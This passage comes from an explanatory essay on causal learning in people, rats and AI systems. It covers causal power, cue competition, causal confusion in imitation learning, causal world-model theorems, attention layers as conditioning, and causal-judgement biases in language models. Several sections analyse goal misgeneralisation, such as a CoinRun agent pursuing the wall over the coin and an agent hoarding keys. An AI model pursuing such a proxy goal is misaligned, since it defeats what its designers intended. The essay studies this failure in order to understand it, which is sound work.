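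These results count strongly against ΔP, but a simpler rule could explain them. In the second experiment, the share of treated patients with headaches went from 92% to 83% to 75% when the power was constant, and from 25% to 50% to 75% when it varied. Someone who ignored the base rate would also have seen much more change in the second case. The students also saw each patient before and after treatment, so they could have considered only those who had no headache before it. Three quarters of these patients developed one in every study where the power was 0.75. This shortcut performs the same division as Cheng's formula but requires no idea of unobserved causes. Liljeholm and Cheng report the same pattern with separate groups of patients, which makes the shortcut harder to use. Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2014) nevertheless dispute the conclusion in a reply that has the same main title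 and describes people's generalisation across contexts as "incoherent".

### The coin, the wall and the missing contrast

Even on Cheng's account, a learner can estimate a cause's power only from a suitable contrast. CoinRun's training levels provided no such contrast because the coin and the wall always appeared together.

The formula shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the coin and the wall act independently, and nothing else produces reward. When the agent reaches both, the probability of reward is

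1 − (1 − q_coin)(1 − q_wall)

Reward always came, so this must equal 1. At least one of the two powers is therefore 1, and the other can be anything from 0 to 1. More levels of the same kind would not narrow down these values. The coin and the wall might also produce reward only when they are together.

Cheng and Novick discuss a similar limit in medicine. If a drug has a side effect both when people swallow it and when they inject it, and nobody has tried another method, the data can't show whether the drug alone is responsible or whether it interacts with each method. They argue that no theory of causal learning should give an answer in this case, because the data don't contain enough information. Similarly, the coin is always at the end of the level in CoinRun's training levels, so a causal learner can't tell from them whether the coin alone produces the reward or whether its location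 matters too.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule does give an answer. In the earlier example, it assigned a strength of 0.8 to the wall, because the wall was more salient, and 0.2 to the coin. These numbers cannot both be causal powers, because two independent causes with powers of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce reward on only 84% of visits, and the agent received it on every visit.

People in this position tend to recognise that they don't know. Liljeholm (2015), in *How multiple causes combine*, showed 108 students two medicines that patients only ever took together. Headaches followed in 16 of 20 cases, and never without medicine. When asked whether one of the two produced headaches, 88 students chose "can't tell". They then had to rate its strength anyway, and the average rating was about 44 out of 100. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would give each of two equally salient medicines a strength of 0.4, so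 judged by their ratings alone, these students would have looked like associative learners who had split the credit between the medicines.

Their uncertainty mostly disappeared once they saw 20 patients who had taken that medicine alone. When 16 of the 20 had headaches, 54 of 58 students said the medicine produced them. When none did, 35 of 50 said it had no influence. But separating two causes can also reveal an interaction and leave people less sure. With another pair of medicines, the students had seen one alone from the start, and most were willing to judge the other. When they later saw the other alone, its effect was not what the pair had suggested, and the number who chose "can't tell" rose from 30 to 68.

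A learner does not need causal concepts to represent its uncertainty. The Kalman filter model of backward blocking would also stay uncertain about how to divide the reward between the coin and the wall, though it would not represent the possibility that each could produce the whole reward alone. For CoinRun, that limitation matters less than whether a learner keeps track of what the data leave open or stores only one number for each feature.

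That difference could change behaviour as soon as the coin moves. A learner that assigned a substantial probability to the coin being the cause of reward would have a reason to take a few extra steps to pick it up on the way to the wall, while one that had concluded the wall was the cause would not.

### Is acting a form of experimenting?

One might object that a reinforcement learning agent acts as well as observes, and that people tell causes from correlates by acting on the world, as when someone pushes a barometer's needle down to see whether a storm follows. An agent that chose its own moves for 200 million steps might therefore seem to have had ample opportunity to learn what caused the reward.

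An agent can tell two possible causes of reward apart only if its actions can make one occur without the other. By turning back or standing still, the CoinRun agent could discover that the reward depended on where it went, not on how much time had passed. But it could not move the coin, and every route to the coin also led to the end of the level, so it could not discover which of the two produced the reward. A doctor whose only tablets contain two medicines has the same problem. Giving the tablets to patients at random would provide excellent evidence about the medicines' combined effect, but none about their separate effects.

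The objection is stronger in the keys-and-chests game, where the agent's own actions produced evidence that a key earned no reward by itself.

When an informative action is available, prediction error gives the agent no incentive to take it once the agent predicts the reward correctly, even if for the wrong reason. As training makes the policy more certain, the agent also varies its behaviour less and produces fewer accidental experiments. Acting therefore helps most when the learner already represents what it does not know, because it could then look for an action that would resolve the uncertainty.

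### What a learner brings to the data

People often reach causal conclusions even when the data do not allow them. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, note that people can systematically judge whether a regularity is causal even when they cannot control for alternative causes and have no innate knowledge of the particular case. More general knowledge can help. In Cheng's example, a rooster crows before every sunrise, but nobody thinks the crowing raises the sun, because experience with other sounds suggests that sound does not lift things.

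A person playing CoinRun would probably guess correctly that the coin matters, since coins are valuable in most games. The guess would come from knowledge of other games, not from the rewards in this one.

In *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation*, Prentis and Bakkour (2025) studied how such expectations affect learning when several causal processes run at once. Suppose A1 always leads to A2, and B1 always leads to B2. If A1 and B1 occur together, an observer also sees A1 followed by B2 and B1 followed by A2, and may learn these spurious links along with the real ones.

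The first simulation used a learner that stores, for each feature, which later features to expect. When only one process ran at a time, the learner eventually earned about the same reward whether the chain of causes had one step or four. When two processes ran together, longer chains made its final performance worse. A version that ignored the spurious links did not have this problem. The real links always lead to the same place, but the spurious ones depend on which features happen to occur together, so they branch at every step and the errors accumulate.

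In their experiment, 100 people built robots from parts such as heads and arms. Each robot produced another robot, and people earned points when the new robot's parts matched a target. For half the participants, each part produced another of the same kind, so heads produced heads, while for the other half each part produced one of a different kind.

The researchers estimated how much the real and spurious links people had recently seen influenced their choices. Real links had more influence, relative to spurious ones, in the group where like produced like. The difference was 0.875 on the logistic regression scale, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.56. One sentence in the preprint calls this influence "weaker", which contradicts the conclusion it is meant to support. The conference paper on the same experiment, *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments*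 (2025), reports the same estimate as a stronger influence. A stronger influence also fits the finding that rewards in this group depended less on how often people had seen a particular robot.

The evidence that this helped people is limited. The group did no better on new combinations of parts, although the simulations had suggested that it should, and the model's measure of bias did not differ between the groups. A model of random choice best fit about a quarter of the participants. The experiment also had no group whose parts lacked familiar categories, so the difference could mean that a correct expectation helped, that a wrong one did harm, or both. A reviewer of the preprint doubted that people already expect a robot's head to determine the head of the robot it builds, and suggested that they learned the pattern during the experiment. Prentis and Bakkour plan a new experiment with longer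 causal chains and a direct measure of which parts people consider related.

The robot task was also easier than CoinRun in that people could pair the same part with different others, so they could eventually have told the real links from the spurious ones without any prior expectation. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so the rewards could not correct a learner's prior expectation. A learner that expected coins to be valuable would learn to seek the coin, and one that expected games to reward reaching the end of a level would learn to seek the wall.

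## Causal direction and the difference between seeing and doing

People also approach the data with a more general expectation that causes produce their effects and not the reverse. Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, based their causal-model theory on this expectation. It holds that people learn links from causes to effects even when they see the effect first, as when someone sees smoke and then finds the fire. An associative learner links whatever comes first to whatever comes next, so here it would learn a link from smoke to fire.

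The two accounts therefore disagree about cue competition. If a switch sets off an alarm, and people only ever press a second switch together with the first, nobody can tell whether the second switch works, because nobody has tried it alone. If instead the alarm turns on a light, and a second light always comes on with the first, the alarm evidently turns on both. People who think in terms of causes should therefore show blocking for a second cause but not for a second effect. An associative learner will treat the two cases alike if the switches or lights always appear before the learner finds out about the alarm.

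### The same cues as causes and as effects

Waldmann and Holyoak tested this with 24 students, who read descriptions of people and answered yes or no to each. In the first 48 descriptions, "yes" was correct whenever the person had pale skin. In the next 96, everyone with pale skin was also underweight. Half the students had read that a virus caused a disease that changed people's appearance, which made the features effects. The others had read that some people's appearance caused a new emotional response in observers, which made the same features causes. Both groups had the same descriptions and correct answers. Students rated whether each feature was a cause (or, in the virus group, an effect) from −10 (definitely not) to +10 (definitely), with 0 for "do not know".

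Students who thought of the features as causes rated low weight far below pale skin. Those who thought of them as effects rated low weight somewhat lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most students in the "cause" group volunteered that they could not decide about weight because they had never seen an underweight person with normal skin.

The "effect" group also gave lower ratings to perspiration, which was normal in everyone described. These students could rule it out as an effect of the disease, because if the disease affected perspiration, the sick people would have shown it. Students in the other group could not rule out that abnormal perspiration would cause the emotional response, because nobody described had it.

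In a second experiment, 20 students rated how well each feature predicted the outcome, and both groups now rated low weight lower than pale skin, as an associative account predicts. Waldmann and Holyoak's explanation is that a diagnosis has to allow for other causes, and someone might be underweight for many reasons. They tested this with 24 more students and a bank alarm, about which people would have no such background knowledge. The cues were either buttons that might switch the alarm on or lights that might show it was on. Students rated the later cue clearly lower only when the cues were buttons.

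### A challenge from the associative side

Shanks and Lopez (1996), in *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, objected that these experiments compared cues that people had seen different numbers of times. The pale skin appeared in both phases and the low weight in only one, so people might rate the pale skin higher even if the cues did not compete. Each group also had only 12 students, too few to treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference.

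Their own experiments mixed all the trials together and compared cues that people had seen equally often. Each critical cue always appeared with a partner, followed by an outcome. The cue was informative if the partner alone was followed by nothing, and redundant if the partner alone was followed by the same outcome. The table gives mean ratings out of 100 for cases where the cues were effects with abstract labels such as "A", so that background knowledge could not help.

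| Cues and outcomes | People | Informative cue | Redundant cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of diseases | 16 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| Warning lights for faults in a chemical plant | 32 | 74.8 | 56.6 |
| Symptoms of diseases, with equal contingencies | 52 | 66.6 | 58.2 |

The first two results do not refute causal-model theory, as Shanks and Lopez acknowledge. The redundant symptom appeared in only half the patients with its disease, because the rest had the partner symptom alone, so the contingency from disease to symptom was 0.5, compared with 1 for the informative symptom. For the last experiment, Shanks and Lopez added other kinds of patient so that both contingencies were 0.5. The gap shrank to about 8 points but remained significant, which is a problem for a theory in which people judge by the contingency from cause to effect.

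Waldmann (2000), in *Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning*, replied that the causal pattern in this experiment was odd, because one disease produced either a particular pair of symptoms or a different single symptom, and never any other combination. Causal-model theory rules out competition between effects only when a common cause produces them independently. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the theory makes no clear prediction for many real diseases, whose symptoms may depend on one another.

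Waldmann answered the objection about unequal exposure with new experiments. He asked 24 students to imagine a box with four coloured lamps on the front and one on the back. The front lamps either controlled the back lamp or came on because of it. Students first learned that one front lamp went with the back lamp, while question marks hid the state of the other front lamps. They then saw that front lamp paired with a second one, and the remaining two paired with each other. When the front lamps were causes, 9 of 12 students rated the second lamp lower than the two in the other pair, although all three had appeared equally often. When the front lamps were effects, all 12 students gave all four lamps the same rating, which for 11 of them was the maximum of 100.

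Shanks and Lopez had also suspected that people in the alarm experiment assumed the second light had been on before anyone mentioned it. Waldmann agrees that this matters, but argues that anyone who believed in a stable common cause would assume the same. He tested this with 30 students, using a disease that produced substances in the blood. When the early records left out a substance introduced later, students rated it about as highly as the established one. When the records showed it was absent, students rated it lower, but the gap narrowed as they saw more cases with the substance present.

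Effects can still be weaker evidence when they have several possible causes. In another of Waldmann's experiments, all 14 students in one group rated two substances equally when the same disease produced both. A different group rated the newer substance much lower as a sign of either disease when two diseases could produce it. The materials here were the same in both groups, and the result supports the earlier explanation about low weight.

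### What people do by default

In *Associative accounts of causal cognition*, Le Pelley, Griffiths and Beesley defend the associative view in its most general form. By associative learning they mean any learning about which events go together, however the mind carries it out, and such learning treats causes and mere signals in the same way. They point out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is only one way to learn associations, so its failure to predict backward blocking, for example, does not refute the whole approach. They also note that people's causal judgements depend on timing, contingency and competing cues much as animal conditioning does, as one would expect if a single general process produced both.

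This version of the view can still be wrong. Any learner that tracks only which events go together must respond in the same way to identical sequences of cues and outcomes, so Waldmann's results count against all such accounts. Le Pelley and colleagues accept this, but they list about as many studies that found equal competition among causes and among effects as studies that found a difference. They suggest that the difference appears when something draws attention to causal order, as when Waldmann asked his students to summarise the causal story before they began.

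A 2005 experiment by López, Cobos and Caño, which also used a box with lights on the front and back, supports this explanation. With ordinary instructions, people showed as much competition among effects as among causes, even if they could correctly describe the causal structure afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers added a reminder that it was very important to take the causal structure into account. Competition was then stronger among causes than among effects, although people understood the structure no better. Le Pelley and colleagues conclude that people can reason about causal direction but by default just learn which cues predict which outcomes. They acknowledge that people may instead find it hard to reverse the order of events in their heads, and so reason causally from the wrong structure.

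People can also know what causes a reward and still be drawn to something that only signals it. In a study that Le Pelley and colleagues describe, people earned money for looking quickly at a diamond on a screen. The colour of a circle signalled whether the available reward was large or small, but looking at the circle before the diamond cancelled the reward. People looked at the circle more often when it signalled a large reward, which cost them more money. They did so just as much when the researchers told them, both at the start and after every cancelled reward, that looking at the circle cancelled it. Glances are partly automatic, so this result may not extend to deliberate choices.

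### Rats that sound their own tone

Causal direction matters most when the learner acts, as when someone pushes down a barometer's needle. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) reported in *Causal Reasoning in Rats* that rats treat a signal differently if they produced it themselves.

In their first experiment, a light was sometimes followed by a tone and at other times by sugar water. For half the rats, clicks replaced the light. If a rat treats the light as a common cause of both, then when it hears the tone, it should infer that the light has just occurred and that sugar may be available. The researchers then put a lever into the cage for the first time. Some rats sounded the tone by pressing the lever, while others heard the same tones without controlling them. A rat that sounded the tone itself has no reason to think the light occurred, so it should expect less sugar.

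The rats did check the feeder less often during a tone they had produced themselves. They did not check less often when they produced a noise that had always come at the same time as the sugar and that a rat could regard as a direct cause of it. The *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006) shows that the evidence was fairly weak. The analysis covered 23 of the 32 rats, because five had not learned to respond to the light and equipment failures lost the data from another four. The difference between the tone and the noise was only just significant (p = 0.05).

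A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared this common-cause training with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar. In a chain, a tone that the rat produces should still lead to sugar. But rats that had produced the tone checked the feeder less while it played, whichever training they had received. The results matched the causal prediction only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when rats that had produced it checked the feeder less after common-cause training but not after chain training.

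Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed response competition as a simpler explanation. A rat that has just pressed a lever is busy with it, so it is less likely to have its nose in the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and replied that rats pressed about equally often whether or not their presses sounded the tone (21 and 19 times on average). But this doesn't rule out response competition, because the rats that produced the tone were always at the lever when it began, while the others could press at any time. The noise condition is better evidence against response competition, since rats that produced the noise checked the feeder as often as those that only heard it. But according to Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Dwyer and colleagues found similar reductions in feeder checking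 in versions of the noise and chain conditions, where the causal account predicts none.

*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) again compared common-cause training with a chain. *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) cites it for another explanation, that the salience of the stimuli can account for the rats' behaviour. A striking event just before the tone might weaken the rat's response to the tone, even if the rat did not regard that event as the tone's cause.

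In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake repeated the test with 20 rats and recorded behaviour continuously. They confirmed the main effect. Rats spent about 1.3 seconds less of the ten-second tone with their noses in the feeder if they had produced the tone by pressing the lever. But the same rats had spent about 1.2 seconds more there in the ten seconds before the tone. Neither reduced expectation nor response competition predicts this rise. The researchers explain it as part of a feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat searches the feeder and then seizes a nearby object such as the lever. Rats whose presses did nothing showed a similar rise and fall around each press, without any tone. The model of this sequence had more adjustable parameters than its rivals, but it fitted the data much better even after a penalty for complexity.

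They also point out that the tone is evidence of the light only if the rat does not know whether the light came on. A rat that can see the lamp is off should not expect sugar in either case. Blaisdell and colleagues removed the bulb before testing in their second experiment, which reduces this problem there but not in the first experiment.

Rats act on indirect knowledge of what their actions lead to. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012) let rats learn that pressing a lever sounded a tone, and later paired the tone with unpleasantly loud clicks. The rats then pressed less, unless they had since become used to the clicks or had heard the tone many times without them. Polack and colleagues think this behaviour looks causal but rests on a chain of associations, from lever to tone and from tone to clicks. They assume that an animal would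 not avoid producing a mere signal, but Bowers and Timberlake object that this assumes the point at issue. A rat with only the chain of associations would avoid the lever whether the tone caused the clicks or just came before them.

The original finding is therefore repeatable, but the evidence that causal reasoning explains it is weak. Dwyer, a critic of the original study, and Waldmann, who co-wrote it, agree in a joint paper that its wider implications depend on ruling out simpler mechanisms, and the later experiments have made that harder.

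### When more information makes a policy worse

A trained agent that learns by watching can fail if it mistakes an effect for a cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so a network can copy the driver accurately by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a network that waits for the light does not brake. A network that could not see the dashboard would have had to learn to brake in response to pedestrians and other cars.

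The light is an effect of braking, but the network uses it as if it were a cause. During training this makes no difference, because the human driver controls the brake and the network only has to predict what the driver does. Once the network controls the brake, the light is no longer linked to the road ahead.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in several simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. Experts often repeat their last action, so this made their behaviour easier to predict, but the networks with the extra information performed worse when they acted on their own. Lower error on recordings of the expert therefore did not guarantee better behaviour, because those recordings contained the same misleading link between one action and the next.

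They trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then used intervention to find the right subset. They either ran the network with different subsets in the environment and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. Both methods provide evidence that the recordings lack.

A car that never brakes because of causal confusion is failing at driving, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised competently pursues something else. Reinforcement learning can also correct causal confusion more easily, because an agent that trains on its own driving loses reward when it fails to brake. In CoinRun, training on the agent's own moves could not correct the mistake, because none of them took it to the wall without also taking it to the coin.

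### Learning to experiment by watching

Watching is more useful if the learner sees someone else experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate recorded behaviour. In one task, an expert changed variables in a small system to discover their unknown causal links, then used what it had learned to make a particular variable as large as possible. One particular causal link never appeared in the recordings. When the trained agent later met a system with that link, it discovered the link by experimenting and used it.

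The agent had therefore learned a strategy of experimenting first and then acting on the results. It would not have learned this by imitating an expert who already knew every system and so never experimented. The agent also needed to be able to intervene when it was tested.

Explanations could make up for missing experiments. In another task, the agent had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the right object differed from the others in several features at once, such as colour and shape, so the features were confounded like the coin and the wall. Some agents also learned to predict a sentence explaining the choice, which mentioned only one of the features and so gave them information that was not in the expert's choices. When the features later pointed to different objects, these agents tended to choose by the feature in the explanations.

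Language models could also continue such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations. Later work found limits to how well they experiment. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, gave language models a task in which certain objects switch on a machine. The models usually succeeded when any one of these objects was enough, but did much worse when the machine needed two of them together. Human adults show a similar bias. If an agent with this bias could experiment in CoinRun, it might miss the possibility that the reward depended on the coin and its location together.

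### When good performance requires a causal model

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that influence its utility. Regret is the difference between the best utility the agent could have expected and what its policy achieves. When regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it, and when regret is zero, the model is exact.

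The theorem covers a single decision that can affect the utility directly but cannot change the other variables on which the utility depends. For example, deciding whether to bring in the washing before a storm has no effect on the weather. The theorem also requires that no single decision is best in every situation, that the shifts include interventions on all the relevant variables and random mixtures of interventions, and that the agent is told which shift it faces. The result holds for almost all environments of this kind, and the exceptions are those whose probabilities happen to balance.

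The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that bringing in the washing is worth 0.8 in any weather, and leaving it out is worth 1 if the day is dry and 0 if there is a storm. Leaving it out is then the better choice when the probability of a storm is below 0.2. Now suppose an intervention prevents any storm with probability *q*. If the probability would otherwise be *s*, it is now (1 − q)s, so an agent with no regret starts leaving the washing out at

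q = 1 − 0.2/s

An observer can calculate *s* by varying *q* and noting where the agent switches. If the agent switches at q = 2/3 when the barometer's needle has fallen by itself, it is acting as if *s* were 0.6. If it switches at q = 1/2 when someone has pushed the needle down, it is acting as if *s* were 0.4. That is the overall storm rate if the needle is naturally low on three days in five. Together, these choices would show that the agent treats a low needle as a sign of storms but not as a cause.

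Here, "learned a causal model" means that an observer could work out the model from the agent's choices across the shifts. It does not imply that the network contains a separate diagram of causes, or that the agent could describe one.

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. The agent receives goals made up of up to *n* simpler goals, in a fixed environment where it can get from any state to any other. An observer could give it a choice between making a certain jump succeed at most *k* times in a series of attempts and making it succeed more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which the agent switches options shows its estimate of the chance of success. If the agent achieves such goals reliably, the error in these estimates is at most roughly proportional to 1/√n. An agent that is only good at immediate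 goals need not have a world model. This theorem requires no distribution shifts, but the recovered model covers only the results of the agent's own actions, whereas the 2024 theorem also covers interventions on other variables.

### An accurate model can serve the wrong goal

Neither theorem determines what the agent pursues. In the 2025 theorem, the goals come from outside the agent, and the same model must serve all of them. An agent that could reliably reach either the coin or the wall on request would know how jumps, monsters and lava work, and this knowledge would be equally useful for either goal.

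The 2024 theorem measures regret against a utility function that the proof takes as given. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on reaching the wall. The agent could have very low regret under every shift in the terrain and the monsters, and reasoning like the theorem's would show that it had an accurate model of both. The model would not need to include the coin, because the coin does not affect this utility.

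If we instead measure regret by the intended reward and include shifts that move the coin, the agent that ignores the coin has high regret, so the theorem does not apply to it. Good performance on the intended task under such shifts would be strong evidence against goal misgeneralisation, but that evidence would come from the performance, not the causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret. Finding that policy again requires a utility function, and if someone supplies the proxy, the result is a good policy for the proxy.

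Knowing the true cause of the reward does not solve the problem either. In the keys-and-chests game, an agent that understood how keys lead to reward would stop collecting spare keys only if it pursued the reward. If it pursued the keys themselves, the same knowledge would help it find them faster. If opening a chest used up a key, such an agent might even learn to leave chests closed. The people who looked at the coloured circle show a mild form of this separation between knowing what leads to reward and pursuing it, since they looked even though they knew that looking cancelled their reward.

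A better causal model can reduce goal misgeneralisation if the agent treats the cause of its past reward as an open question and aims to act on the answer. That aim is part of the agent's goal, and a more accurate model of the world does not supply it. If the agent already pursues the wall, a more accurate model mainly helps it get there with fewer mistakes, including fewer of the detours that would have brought it to the coin by accident.

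## Cue competition and causal judgement inside a prompt

The goals discussed so far mostly came from training, which changes a network's weights. A language model can also learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Gopher, for instance, learned from the ten examples in its prompt to ask a question before answering.

A network that learned its weights by error correction may learn from a prompt without any error correction. In training, gradient descent corrects the weights after each error, but no outside procedure does this while the model reads a prompt. The model's attention layers carry information from earlier examples to later positions in the text, and what they carry depends on what training taught them to store.

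### Attention as conditioning

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label and the value like the content filed under it. The layer compares the current token's query with earlier keys and retrieves mostly the values whose keys match. Linear attention, a cheaper variant, does not keep the earlier tokens separately. It combines them in one table of numbers, S, and each new key *k* and value *v* change the table by

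S ← S + kᵀv

This makes the layer return more of *v* the next time it receives something like *k*. The rule only adds up pairings, so each one strengthens the link by the same amount whether or not the layer could already predict the outcome.

DeltaNet, another variant, uses a different update:

S ← S + βkᵀ(v − kS)

The table already returns kS for that key, so the bracket is a prediction error. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that this update matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term. The key represents the cues present, the value is the outcome, S holds the associative strengths and β is the learning rate. If the key for two cues is the sum of their separate keys, kS adds their predictions and the cues share one error.

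DeltaNet should therefore show blocking, and Qiao derives exactly how much. Suppose a prompt pairs cue A with an outcome *p* times, and each pairing removes a fraction α of the error. When cue B joins A, the remaining error is (1 − α)ᵖ. In a control prompt, the early pairings use an unrelated cue, so the error is still 1 when A and B first appear together. From then on the error shrinks at the same rate in both prompts, so B's final strength in the first prompt is (1 − α)ᵖ times its strength in the control. The blocking index, which is the share of learning that B loses, is

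1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

With α = 0.3 and ten early pairings, the index is 0.97, as in the earlier example of Kamin's experiment. The number of later pairings does not affect it. For linear attention, the index is zero.

A trained network might not behave like its update rule, because it also learns its own keys, values and learning rates. Qiao trained networks with one or two layers on an artificial task of remembering which cue went with which outcome, then tested them on conditioning experiments that were not in their training. To measure blocking, he presented B together with a cue that predicted a different outcome. If B's association with its own outcome was weak, the output moved towards the other outcome.

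| Attention | Blocking index from the rule (α = 0.3, p = 8) | Blocking score after training | Share of an old association left after new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.942 | 0.259 | 0.065 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.020 | 0.689 |
| Softmax | no such rule | 0.006 | 0.676 |

The scores are for one-layer networks and use a different scale from the index, so only their order can be compared. Blocking inside the trained DeltaNet layers was only about half what the formula gives. Nearly all of this shortfall arose because the networks did not represent A and B together as the sum of A and B. Soto similarly explained failures to find blocking in animals by suggesting that they may treat two cues as a new whole.

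Softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, showed almost no blocking. It keeps every earlier token and averages their values according to how well their keys match the query. When the query is B, the occasions when B appeared get the most weight, and the outcome followed on all of them. The weighting does not depend on whether A had already predicted the outcome. This result came from one softmax layer, so it does not establish that a large language model would show no blocking. A large model has many layers, and Qiao cites work showing that transformers can carry out steps of gradient descent within a prompt.

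Backward blocking distinguishes two kinds of error correction. DeltaNet takes one step per example, while MesaNet, another attention variant, recalculates the best fit to all the examples so far. Both methods are designed to reduce the same squared error. In a backward blocking prompt, A and B are first paired with an outcome together, and then A is paired with it alone. DeltaNet then leaves B's strength unchanged, like the basic Rescorla–Wagner rule, or raises it if the keys for A and B overlap. MesaNet lowers it almost to zero, like the Kalman filter.

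### Overwriting and renewal

The last column of the table comes from prompts that paired a cue with one outcome and later with another. DeltaNet mostly overwrote the first association, whereas linear and softmax attention blended the two. A correction late in a prompt might therefore replace an earlier statement in a DeltaNet layer but only dilute it in a linear or softmax attention layer.

Softmax attention also showed renewal, a well-known effect in animals. An animal may stop responding to a tone that no longer brings food, then respond again when it returns to the place where it first learned about the tone. Qiao used a context token in place of a location. The lost response returned by 38.8% in one-layer softmax networks and 43.8% in two-layer ones, beyond what the separate effects of the cue and the context would add up to. The original examples were still in memory, and the old context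 made them the best match again.

Of 21 networks with error-correcting layers, 18 showed no such renewal. This is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems, because the one-layer DeltaNet networks had little to recover. They lost only 13.9% of their response when the cue appeared without the outcome, and 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced those trials. The three networks that did show renewal were among those that had lost the most.

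These networks are tiny, and nobody has run the tests on full-scale language models. Some large models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, now combine softmax layers with error-correcting ones, so the predictions apply to layers in use today. But other layers could hide or change the effects.

### Judging a medicine that does nothing

Language models can also give causal judgements in words. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgements with 1,000 lists of patients. Each list recorded whether each of 20 to 100 patients took a treatment and whether they recovered. Recovery was always equally common with and without the treatment, so ΔP was zero. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

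| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Recalled medical knowledge cannot explain these ratings, because the models rated invented treatments for invented diseases at least as highly as real ones. But the study had no lists in which the treatment worked, so it could not identify a model that was sensitive to contingency but reluctant to use the bottom of the scale. Such a model might rate a useless treatment 40 and a good one 90, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers. They also did not test people. In the experiment by Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, students too gave positive ratings to rays that made no difference, with average ratings as high as 43. Carro and colleagues used models from 2024 and did not instruct them to reason step by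 step.

Newer models still read connections into weak evidence. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with 100 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants read two ambiguous stories, one involving a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and rated how far the events were connected from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 6.98 when records confirmed one. It could tell confirming evidence from contrary evidence, but it treated ambiguous evidence as nearly conclusive.

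The other two tasks are less convincing. In one, 18 of 26 statements about one group were favourable, as were 9 of 13 about another. The proportions are equal, yet GPT-5.2 chose a teammate from the smaller group only 12% of the time, compared with 46% for people. Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour, but preferring the group with more evidence is not obviously a mistake. Also, 100 samples from one model are not like 100 different people, because a slight preference repeated in every sample can produce a lopsided total. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the models' bias on this task and on the stories, but on average they remained further from neutral than people were.

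### Two causes of one effect

An alarm may sound because of an intruder or the wind. If it sounds and the night turns out to be windy, an intruder becomes less likely. This inference is called explaining away. It involves competition between causes, as blocking does, but it concerns whether a known cause was present rather than whether a candidate is a cause at all.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models eleven problems of this form that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. The problems described two independent causes of one effect, in stories about the weather, the economy or society, and asked for probabilities from 0 to 100. They gave no base rates or causal strengths, so no single number was right, and the researchers looked for patterns in the answers, such as how much a second cause lowered the probability of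 the first once the effect had occurred.

People explained away only weakly, with a drop of about 9 percentage points. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier paper on the same problems, reports that 24 of 30 models and model settings explained away more than people did. The models included o3 and versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. When told nothing about the effect, most models also treated the two causes as independent, as the instructions implied. People tended to think that one cause made the other more likely, as one would expect if they simply associated things in the same story. A minority of models made the same mistake, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

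People's weak explaining away need not be a mistake. If each cause is present half the time and has a causal power of 0.8, the right amount of explaining away depends on how often something unmentioned sets off the alarm.

| Chance that something unmentioned sets off the alarm | Probability of an intruder, no wind | Probability of an intruder, wind | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
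| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

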